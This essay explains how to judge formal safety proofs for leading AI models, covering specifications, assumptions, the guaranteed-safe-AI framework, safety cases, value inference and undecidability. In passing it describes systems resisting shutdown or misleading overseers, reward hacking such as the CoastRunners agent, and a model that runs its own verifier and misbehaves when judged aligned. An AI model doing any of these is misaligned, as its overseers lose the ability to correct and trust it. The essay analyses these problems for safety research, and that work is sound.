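# Formal safety proofs for leading machine learning models and how to judge whether one qualifies

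## What a formal safety proof claims

A formal safety proof for a machine learning model is a mathematical derivation showing that the model has a stated safety property in every situation of a stated kind. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers specify exactly what a program or chip must do and then prove that it does so. Wing noted in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use such methods on hardware and software. Extending them to AI is much more ambitious. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro called proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.

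Anyone assessing a claimed safety proof has to establish what it covers before checking whether it is correct, because a correct theorem about a toy model gives no assurance about a product that millions of people use. In late 2026, state-of-the-art models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first two lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 4 Neon with them.

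### From a model to an agent

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and evaluates the function again, building a reply one token at a time. The model's weights determine which function it is. These are numerical settings, billions of them in leading models, that training adjusts repeatedly until the predictions score well. The weights stop changing when training ends. The model is then as well defined as the function x² + 1, so mathematicians can, in principle, prove theorems about it.

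Proving a machine learning model safe is difficult because nobody wrote the function it computes. A proof can follow the structure of a programmer's code, where named parts and loops each serve some purpose. Wing compared a neural network to a mass of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write, though she called the comparison crude. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) thought a network with thousands of parameters (roughly, weights) was already hard to model, even with its training frozen. Today's leading models are at least a million times that size, and verifying trained weights has become a research field of its own.

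An agent is the same function inside a loop. A surrounding program reads each output, carries out any action it specifies (running code, opening a web page, sending a message), appends the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop can run for a long time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two systems, which share one underlying model, took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form.

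A safety guarantee can weaken as a system takes more steps, because small chances of error accumulate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the arithmetic. Suppose a proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and this description goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the proved property holds in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99.9% for one step and about 61% for 500. A guarantee that is strong for a single reply may therefore be weak for an agent that uses the same weights over many steps.

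### How a proof differs from a test

In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Such a proof can show that a program works on infinitely many inputs without anyone running it. For example, a program can sort a list of numbers by taking them one at a time and inserting each into its proper place in a new list. The new list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Each insertion keeps the list in order and neither loses nor duplicates any numbers. So after every insertion, the new list is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. When the input runs out, the program has therefore sorted all of it, whatever its length.

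Because the rules of a formal proof are fixed, a machine can check the steps. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. This asymmetry is much of the attraction for AI safety. The check gives the same result no matter who found the proof, so a person can accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust. In practice, people write and check such proofs in proof assistants, of which Lean is the best known.

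Tests show how a system behaves only in the cases tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One might infer that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, though a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of the same result. The inference also depends on driving conditions staying the same. If other drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the earlier miles become much weaker evidence. Chatbots also face people who actively look for failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

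A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, and an average can hide the failures that matter for safety. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted only consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

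No one can close the gap by testing every input, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10⁴⁶, different prompts of exactly ten tokens, which is about the length of a short sentence. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even with only 100 sensible choices at each position, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens. And since the software picks tokens at random, running each prompt once would not show every response the model might give.

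*A list of core AI safety problems* makes the logical point that if people have tested a property on only some of the possible cases, only an argument about all cases can rule out failure in the rest. Such an argument can exist even when there are infinitely many cases. For example, insertion sort has infinitely many possible inputs, but the proof that it works fits in a paragraph because inserting an item in its correct place always leaves a sorted list sorted. Neural networks seem to lack this kind of regularity.

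An argument in prose can also cover all cases. For example, a developer might argue that training rewarded honest answers, so the model will be honest with everyone. But no fixed rule leads from the premise to the conclusion, so no checker can confirm the argument, though it may be persuasive and even right. A reader has to judge whether the conclusion follows and whether "honest" means the same thing in both places.

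### The five parts of a claim

Formal verification has a standard notation for what a proof establishes. Wing writes M ⊨ P for "the model M satisfies the property P", and E, M ⊨ P where the result depends on the environment E in which M runs. Seshia and colleagues start from the same three ingredients under other letters and add A, the assumptions about the environment that suffice for the property to hold. Learned systems often produce random outputs in uncertain surroundings, so a claim about them needs one more item: a bound d, meaning a proved upper limit, on the probability of failure. Put together, a complete claim reads:

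*For model M, in every situation in E, given assumptions A, property P holds, with failure probability at most d.*

In symbols, the proof claims that if A is true, then Pr(M violates P in e) ≤ d for every situation e in E. The examples below fill in this form for a sorting program and for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice.

| Part | Sorting program | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| M, the model | About twenty lines of code | Billions of weights, plus the rule for picking tokens |
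| E, the situations | Every finite list of whole numbers | Every conversation up to the longest the model accepts |
| A, the assumptions | Compiler and processor work as documented; there is enough memory | The same, plus a world model covering users and what they do with advice |
| P, the property | The output is in ascending order and has the same entries as the input | No reply gives harmful advice |
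| d, the failure probability | 0 | Perhaps one in a million per conversation |

A sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. If the specification, the precise mathematical statement of P, leaves out the second requirement, a prover could correctly verify a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. A specification can therefore miss what its author meant even for a task this simple.

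P is the hardest entry to fill in for the chatbot, for reasons that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, often in complicated ways. Unlike the sorting property, which concerns only inputs and outputs, this property therefore concerns outcomes, and the proof needs a detailed world model. One could instead require that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but someone would first have to find a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm". A measurable stand-in, such as a list of forbidden topics, may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

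Some safety properties are easier to define. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of the learned component. Formally defining what counts as recognising a pedestrian is very hard, but it is easy to write a rule that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from any object. Tegmark and Omohundro give similar examples from security, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. These properties are worth proving, but they fall far short of harmlessness. Wing's caveat applies to what they leave out: people can verify only what they manage to formalise, and some desirable properties may not be formalisable.

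E and A are easy to confuse. E is the range of situations the proof covers, while A is what the prover assumes about all of them. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) defines an assumption as a restriction on which states the system might be in and which mathematical models might describe it. A sound verifier never wrongly returns "safe", but its result applies only to the system as restricted by the assumptions. If an assumption is false of the real system, the theorem is still true but gives no assurance about that system.

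For sorting, A concerns compilers and processors, which engineers can check separately, but for the chatbot it includes claims about human behaviour. Seshia and colleagues explain that in the older successes of verification, provers could let the environment do anything within loose constraints, including things it would never do in reality, so a successful proof was safe to rely on. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables, and giving the environment that much freedom produces many spurious failures. The prover can restrict the environment until the proof succeeds, but this risks excluding things that do happen.

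Wing describes a related problem with data. Developers don't need P to hold for every possible input distribution, so someone has to specify which distributions the proof should cover. That choice may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. One remedy she suggests is to check the specification by a separate method, such as statistical tools.

Loose descriptions of verification tend to go wrong on these two entries. A proof's guarantee holds under all conditions in E, provided A is true. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, credits formal verification with guarantees that hold "under all possible conditions", which is too strong if taken literally. The agenda itself concedes that verification cannot eliminate all risks.

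The bound d needs a unit. If d is one failure in a million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day could stay within the bound and still give harmful advice in 100 of them daily. It also matters whether the bound applies to each situation or to an average. A model that fails in one conversation in a million on average may fail every time on one particular prompt, and an attacker who learns that prompt can keep using it. In the five-part form, the bound must hold for each situation in E, which is the stricter reading.

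### Three properties a proof might concern

Value alignment means that a system pursues what the people it serves want or value. Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent them, for instance by disabling an off switch or misleading the person who would press it. Task minimisation means that a system does its assigned task with no more optimisation, resources or side effects than the task needs. For example, an assistant with this property that was asked to book a flight would not also rearrange the user's calendar or open extra accounts in case they were useful later.

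"Task minimisation" is a rare phrase. Researchers mostly write about task-directed systems, which do a bounded job and have no open-ended goal; mild optimisation, which means stopping at a good enough result; and low impact, which means leaving the rest of the world mostly unchanged.

Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. A system could pursue exactly what its users want and still resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from helping them. A corrigible system could do serious damage before anyone thought to correct it. An assistant can book flights with perfect efficiency for a user who is paying with stolen cards.

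## Setting the criteria for acceptance

A judge should decide what would count as a qualifying proof before reading a candidate. Almost any theorem about a learned system leaves something out, and a judge who has already seen the proof can easily call the omission trivial or fatal depending on the result they hoped for. Forecasting platforms are a good source of criteria fixed in advance, because question writers have to set the terms before anyone knows the answer.

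### Terms in forecasting questions

One such question, *Conditional on safe AGI being developed, will there be significant mathematical results*, is about mathematics that would prove the AGI safe. It was posted on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly play money. In April 2025 it had seven traders and stood at 24%. Its author, vluzko, wanted to know whether safe AI implies a deep theoretical understanding of it, and declined to define AGI.

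The comments are more informative than the odds. One trader asked how anyone could establish that an AGI was "safe" without mathematical results, and whether a single day without a death would be enough or killing a terrorist would disqualify it. The terms leave these questions open. Another trader, Jacob Pfau, asked about results that are suggestive but nowhere near formalising complete safety. vluzko replied that it would depend on how suggestive they were, and compared the situation to P versus NP, the unsolved problem of whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have many intermediate results and are broadly confident about the answer, but they have no proof. vluzko would count a similar understanding of safe AI as enough for YES.

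This market could therefore pay out even without any safety proof. A formal proof would presumably count too, so 24% is a rough upper limit on the probability the traders gave to one, given safe AGI. The market had seven traders, which makes this figure weak evidence either way.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that pools probability estimates, have considered the broader question of whether anyone will solve the control problem before a "weak" form of AGI exists. In December 2024, the combined forecast of 211 people was 1%. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a contest essay from 2022, explains that the control problem covers alignment and other approaches, such as constraining what an AI can do. A solution that arrives after AGI counts as a no, even if it comes before superintelligence.

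The forecast had been 10% in April 2022. Forecasters also came to expect AGI much sooner, so the fall may reflect a shorter deadline as much as less optimism about solving the control problem. Their median date for AGI was 2037 when the essay appeared, and by 2026 Metaculus forecasters had moved it to September 2027. The question is also a poor proxy for safety proofs. Developers could solve the control problem through engineering, without a theorem, and someone could prove a theorem about one chatbot in one domain while the control problem remained unsolved.

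Some markets have terms so lenient that a YES would mean very little. Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?* concerns a British research programme run by the funding agency ARIA. A gatekeeper is a component that checks an AI system's actions before they take effect. A trader asked whether the AI being checked had to be advanced, since a weak version could be useful in basic factory automation or even a thermostat. The answer was that it did not, and that ordinary quality assurance would count, even where failure would not be catastrophic.

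Other questions depend on people's judgment. Manifold's *What will be true about safe AI?* resolves when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, agrees that "provably safe AI" exists, but it sets no criteria for the proof. In *Long list of AI questions*, Mathers, Leech and colleagues (2023) drafted a question on whether regulators in the EU, the US or China will require "mathematical certainty" about the safety of models before deployment. They thought it suitable for a forecasting tournament but did not define the phrase. For many of their questions, they rely on a "resolution council", a panel that decides subjectively. Such a panel can handle unforeseen cases, but researchers cannot know in advance what they must prove to satisfy it.

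A wager about flawed proofs, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, has much tighter terms. The predicted event occurs only if a faulty proof passes an automated check called Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and they miss the flaw for at least 48 hours. A judge could likewise name the reviewers, the tools and the minimum review time beforehand.

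vluzko's question has no terms on whether a prover may change the model, restrict its environment or make simplifying assumptions. These are the concessions a prover is most likely to need, so a judge has to find rules for them elsewhere.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) proposes a framework with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and outsiders can audit that certificate.

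For example, the world model for a delivery drone might give the probabilities of the drone's next positions for each wind speed and motor command. The specification might require the drone to stay at least ten metres from any person. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the probability that the drone breaks this rule during a flight in the modelled world. If real gusts are stronger than those in the model, the certificate gives no assurance about the real drone. In the five-part form of a claim, the specification is P, the verifier's bound is d, and the accuracy of the world model is one of the assumptions in A.

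Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For world models, the scale starts at level 0, where there is no explicit model and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models that researchers can test against those in the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the chosen properties guarantee safety in every possible world.

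The scale for specifications runs from none, through standards learned from human feedback, to a complete encoding of everything people might want. The scale for verifiers starts at no quantitative guarantee, then moves up to increasingly thorough tests, then to estimates that approach the true probability as computing time grows, and finally to proved bounds.

A high grade for one component does not make up for a low grade for another. Suppose a prover shows that a chatbot's replies earn a "harmless" rating from a second, learned network with probability at least 0.999999. The verifier is excellent, but the specification is whatever the second network computes, so the guarantee inherits any mistakes in that network.

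The framework has no scale for rating the model itself, so someone could score well on all three components with a network too small to be useful. Judging claims about leading models therefore requires a further criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that their framework may not be the only route to such guarantees, and mention extracting readable policies from trained networks as another.

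### The case for demanding proof

Tegmark and Omohundro would require an AI system that recommends an action to supply a proof that the action is safe, and cheap, very reliable hardware would check the proof. Even a hostile system, or one that nobody understands, could get an action approved only by supplying a valid proof. They hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails", formal limits on what actions can occur.

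Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish between a world with AGI that happens to be safe and one that people have extremely high confidence is safe. Without a proof of safety, they think malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities. On this view, more testing is a poor substitute for proof, because an attacker more capable than the testers can search where they did not.

The lack of a safety proof is a good reason to look for a vulnerability, but it does not show that there is one. Supporters sometimes cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system really has must have a proof. Under the theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms and violates the property, but that structure need not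 be the real system, because the axioms may be too weak. For example, a world model that puts no limit on wind speed allows gusts that would bring down any drone, but an attacker cannot exploit gusts that never occur. A proof can also exist but be too long for anyone to write down, as a case-by-case check of every prompt would be.

The more practical dispute is about specifications. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discussed a proposal that would require formal proof that synthesised DNA is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what all human DNA does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. The thousand years is a figure of speech, and AI may shorten the time a great deal. AI systems are also now good at finding proofs, which was the main obstacle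 to verifying much software. But the objection holds even if proofs are easy to find, because nobody can yet write down the statement to prove about DNA.

Tegmark's later version of the proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require a proof about the neural network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark proposed that people write a specification and an AI system write both the code and a proof that the code meets it. People would then run the code instead of deploying the network. In his group's tests, AI systems wrote both the code and a valid proof for 27% of tasks in Lean and 44% in the programming language Rust. When the systems were given the code and had to write only the proof, their success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

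A theorem about a program that a leading model wrote may be an excellent reason to run that program, but it proves nothing about the model, which could still give harmful advice in its next conversation.

### Safety cases as the alternative

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long asked for safety cases in nuclear power and offshore oil. OpenAI introduced them for its models in 2026, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

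A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for example that a model will not give users material help in making a biological weapon. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as that a filter catches nearly all requests for such help, and that staff notice and cut off anyone who keeps trying. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or a record of attacks by hired testers. Reviewers look for weak evidence and for routes to harm that the argument doesn't cover.

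This approach can deal with harms that nobody knows how to define mathematically, which is a large advantage over proof. Its weakness, as with any argument in prose, is that no checker can confirm the step from evidence to conclusion. Numbers can also make the argument look more rigorous than it is. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and staff miss one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one in 100,000, but this is the correct overall rate only if the two kinds of miss are independent. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the staff, the rate is one in 1,000, and an attacker will look for exactly those requests.

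A strong safety proof would probably appear inside a safety case, as the evidence for one of its claims. The proof shows that the safety property P follows from the assumptions A, but someone still has to show that A is true of the deployed system. That takes measurement and argument, because no derivation can establish that users behave as the world model assumes.

### A grid of lenient and strict readings

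The grid below is original analysis, not a published standard. It gives three readings of each concession that a prover might ask for.

| Criterion | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification of the model | Any model built to be provable | A changed model of equal performance | The released weights, unchanged |
| Environment | A toy world | A stated real domain | Open deployment |
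| Assumptions | Idealised | Testable | Established for this system |

The judge should define "equal performance" before the proof is submitted by naming the benchmarks, the largest tolerable drop in score and the date of the comparison. The date matters because a model that matches last year's leader may no longer be state of the art. The definition should also cover the consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured, because a prover's changes could reduce it while preserving the model's average accuracy on single tries.

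A toy world is a setting designed for the theorem, such as a grid of squares or a two-player game. A stated real domain, such as refund requests at one retailer or a warehouse robot on a single site, has boundaries that an outsider can check. Open deployment covers any input from users, including deliberate attempts to break the system.

An idealised assumption, such as that users never make mistakes, is known to be false. A testable assumption might be true, and an experiment could show if it were false. An established assumption has already passed such a test on the system in question, or has its own proof.

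*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves exact corrigibility for a single round of an off-switch game, a simple mathematical model of a machine that a person may want to shut down. The agent has five separate utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), ranked in strict priority. The theorem gets the lenient grade in the first two rows of the grid because it covers a model built to be provable, in a toy world. It may still be valuable as a guide to design, but it does not qualify as a safety proof of a commercial chatbot.

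Provers can make one criterion easier to meet by making another harder, so a judge has to grade the criteria together. Suppose a proof claims to cover every possible conversation in open deployment but assumes that no user tries to deceive the model. The judge should grade it as covering only conversations with honest users. Wrappers can also make a model easier to prove safe by making it less useful. A model that refuses every request is easy to prove harmless, and one that answers only a short list of questions is not much harder. The performance comparison should therefore use the system with all its restrictions switched on.

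If the criteria are too lenient, people will mistake true theorems for assurances they do not give. A commenter on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* objected that the research agenda began with superhuman AI, but its examples of what people could prove were correct implementations of prediction markets and quadratic voting (a scheme in which extra votes on one issue cost progressively more). The commenter welcomed the lower ambition as more feasible, but said it left many dangers untouched, such as bioweapons created with AI, and could not see how the agenda was an alternative to pausing AI development. Customers and regulators who hear "provably safe" are likely to read a narrow guarantee as a broad one and rely on it in situations that E leaves out.

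Criteria can also be too strict. The strict reading of every row would require established assumptions about how millions of strangers will behave, including people who set out to cause trouble. Even the proofs engineers rely on for chips assume that the physical hardware works within stated limits. Under such a strict standard, the answer would be "no" every year, whatever researchers achieved, and developers would have no reason to build models that are easier to verify. If regulators read "mathematical certainty" this way, the rule in the draft question by Mathers and colleagues would amount to a ban.

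The middle column is the lowest standard that justifies calling something a safety proof of a leading model, and a claim should meet it in every row. A strict grade in one row cannot make up for a lenient grade in another. For example, a theorem about the exact weights of GPT-6.2 Astra in a toy world still covers only that toy world. For assumptions, the middle reading also requires somebody to run the tests before anyone relies on the guarantee. A developer who wants to advertise a proof for a product already on sale should also meet the strict reading of the first row, because customers are using the released weights and not the version that was easier to verify.

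## Judging a proof of value alignment

A theorem of value alignment is easy to state once someone has defined what people want. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, write this definition as a program J that takes an input i and the model's output o and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The property P is then that J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i.

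Given J, the proof can be short. Melo and colleagues run J on each output before release, and when it returns 0 they substitute a stock reply that J accepts. The combined system satisfies P whatever the model's weights are, provided that the model always finishes its computation and J accepts at least one reply to every input. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in writing J, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has such a program for a general-purpose chatbot, since it would have to predict what each user does with a reply and weigh the results as that user would. Anyone judging an alignment proof should therefore read the specification first and expect to spend most of their time on it.

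### Candidate specifications

The simplest candidate is a known reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The theorem would be that the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, earns the highest possible total reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a learning agent that got a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by crashing round in circles, without ever finishing the course. Even with a correct proof that no policy could score higher, the agent could still have failed to finish the course.

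A more demanding specification uses the reward function R that people really have and limits the system's regret. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy under R minus that of the system's policy π:

Reg(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R)

A theorem might show that the model's regret is at most 1% of the worst possible regret. Such a bound allows small mistakes and weights each one by how much it harms people. But the prover has to either know the reward function R or prove the bound for every R that people might have.

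Agreement is a weaker target. The system and the people it serves each estimate how good an outcome is, and the theorem is that their estimates differ by at most a tolerance ε, except with some small probability δ. Nobody has to know the true value, so the theorem can hold even if everyone is wrong in the same way. A system could also satisfy it by changing people's minds.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

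The usual way to find R is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine R. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If p is perfectly rational, −p is "anti-rational" and always picks the worst option. A rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R therefore act identically in every situation.

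Suppose a woman orders tea every morning and never coffee. She may like tea and choose well, prefer coffee but always order what she likes least, or not care and order tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders in every café, however long we watch her. But if she likes tea, an assistant that accepted the second explanation would bring her the wrong drink.

Any reward function fits any policy if one may choose the planner freely. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how this limits regret bounds. Let R be the reward function for which the best and worst policies differ most in expected reward, and let G be that difference, which is the largest possible regret. The best policy under −R is the worst under R, so any policy's regrets under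 R and −R add up to G, and one of them must be at least G/2. A prover who can rule out neither R nor −R therefore cannot prove a regret bound below G/2.

Choosing the simplest account, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does not work here either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward, flipping the signs of both adds almost nothing to that length. Degenerate accounts, such as "she orders tea whatever she wants", are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to include people's quirks. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove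 the point about flipped signs for any reasonable programming language, but they offer only qualitative support for their conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex.

Extra assumptions about the planner can restore identifiability, so that behaviour determines the reward function R except for differences that do not affect preferences. For example, if people always choose optimally, observing them in a wide enough range of environments determines R except for its scale and an added constant.

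Noisy rationality is the milder assumption that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, someone who picks tea 88% of the time and coffee 12% values tea about 2 units more, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The inference works only if mistakes are random. A man who means to go to bed early but stays up late every night will look as if he wants to be tired. A prover can instead assume a list of biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer both R and the strength of each bias. Evans and colleagues have done this, but the result depends on having the right list.

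All of these assumptions belong in A. Experiments can refute parts of them, since noisy rationality predicts definite patterns of choice and systematic biases break those patterns. But no experiment on choices can exclude the account with both signs flipped, because it predicts the same choices. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem, because answers are behaviour too, and interpreting them still requires assuming that people are roughly honest and know what they want.

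Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. Strictly, they fail the middle grade for assumptions, which requires that an experiment could show each one to be false. A judge must either make an exception for premises as modest as rough honesty or reject every proof about inferred values in advance. The exception seems reasonable as long as the prover explicitly states the premise.

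### How much communication agreement takes

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses how hard it is for agents to agree. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and K objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. For each objective, a function f gives each of D possible states a score between 0 and 1. The agents are unsure which state they are in and start with different beliefs. They exchange messages and revise their beliefs until, on every objective, the expected scores of every pair of agents differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. If f scores the harmlessness of a reply, a person who expects 0.82 and a system that expects 0.79 agree at ε = 0.05.

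Earlier frameworks relied on stronger assumptions than Nayebi's for their guarantees. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a person's reward function while helping them, and the theory assumes that both start with the same beliefs. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human, who must be a correct and unbiased judge. Nayebi makes neither assumption. However, the lower bounds apply to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages. If agreement is difficult for these agents, it is unlikely to be easier for real people and models.

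The most general result is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs on the order of K × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication, where K is the number of objectives and N is the number of agents. Roughly, each pair of agents has to settle each objective to a precision of ε. With 1,000 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 6.6 billion bits. That is less than a gigabyte and hardly an obstacle, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows extremely large, as it would if each state needed its own objective.

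The number of states, D, can be a bigger problem. Nayebi proves a stronger bound for agents that revise their beliefs gradually and first work out a common starting point in a particular standard way. These agents need on the order of K × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. If the states are just the possible ten-token prompts, D is about 10⁴⁷, so even with ν = 0.01 the formula gives about 10⁴⁵ bits for each pair of agents and each objective.

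Agents with limited computing power that learn about each other by sampling may also need at least 1/ν samples, up to a constant factor, to find a difference of ν between their beliefs. A disagreement about a one-in-a-billion event could take a billion samples to discover. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits gaps between its reward and what people want, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space.

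That conclusion is broader than the theorems support. The lower bounds hold for the worst-case objectives and beliefs, but human values may have structure that makes agreement easier. For example, one rule against deception can settle millions of states at once. Nayebi also gives a protocol by which ideal agents always reach agreement, after a number of messages that grows in proportion to D. He recommends using small sets of values and putting extra effort into the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. Under one protocol, two computationally limited agents imitating ideal ones could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with a tolerance of one half, but a better protocol might need far fewer.

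The bounds also concern the work of reaching agreement, which a prover with a finished specification has already done. They therefore don't rule out a proof of alignment with a short list of values. But they are a good reason to doubt a claim to cover "all human values" if the prover cannot explain where so much information came from.

Agreement of this kind would not resolve moral disputes, because all of Nayebi's agents use the same f for a given objective and disagree only about which state they are in. If two people know all the facts and still score an outcome differently, the model needs either a separate objective for each person or states that record whose standard applies.

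### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that mathematics already rules out any verification of alignment. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which says that if some programs have a given property and others lack it, and the property concerns only what programs compute, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Such a property is called undecidable.

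*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such an algorithm existed. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so the algorithm could be used to find out whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in general.

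Melo and colleagues describe a more direct version, in which a model contains a copy of the verifier used to check it, runs that copy on itself and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned". The same problem applies to a model that an attacker may have altered in any way, because the altered model could be any program.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that returns the right verdict on every program, so a judge can dismiss any claim to have one. The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, insertion sort provably sorts lists correctly, even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program does. The theorem also allows a verifier that answers "don't know" when it cannot decide a case.

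If a model has fixed weights, always stops and accepts inputs of L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues note that one could run J on the output for each, which would give either a complete proof or a counterexample. This also works when the model chooses tokens at random, because the number of replies of limited length is finite, and the exact probability of failure is a finite sum. A formal proof can therefore settle the question in principle, provided J is also a program that always stops.

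Even short prompts are far too numerous to check one by one, so a usable proof would need a method that covers them all with a feasible amount of computation.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but consider it useless for superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. This objection partly applies to agents. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out that a language model that always stops can run inside a loop that never does. They propose a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. If the developer also limits the agent's memory and the length of what its tools return, the system is finite again. The claim should state these limits.

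Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this certifies only one fixed system. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on every possible finite hardware configuration, or whether a safe program will still be safe after it rewrites itself. Both points are correct and are good reasons to ask for a new proof after each update. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, and a claim about model M concerns only one such system.

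Gumbau Mezquita's wider conclusion, that genuinely general AI can never be persistently certifiable as safe, does not follow if a developer permits only changes that come with a new proof, though the developer would then have to refuse some safe changes. Gumbau Mezquita fairly treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but the remaining system could still be very capable.

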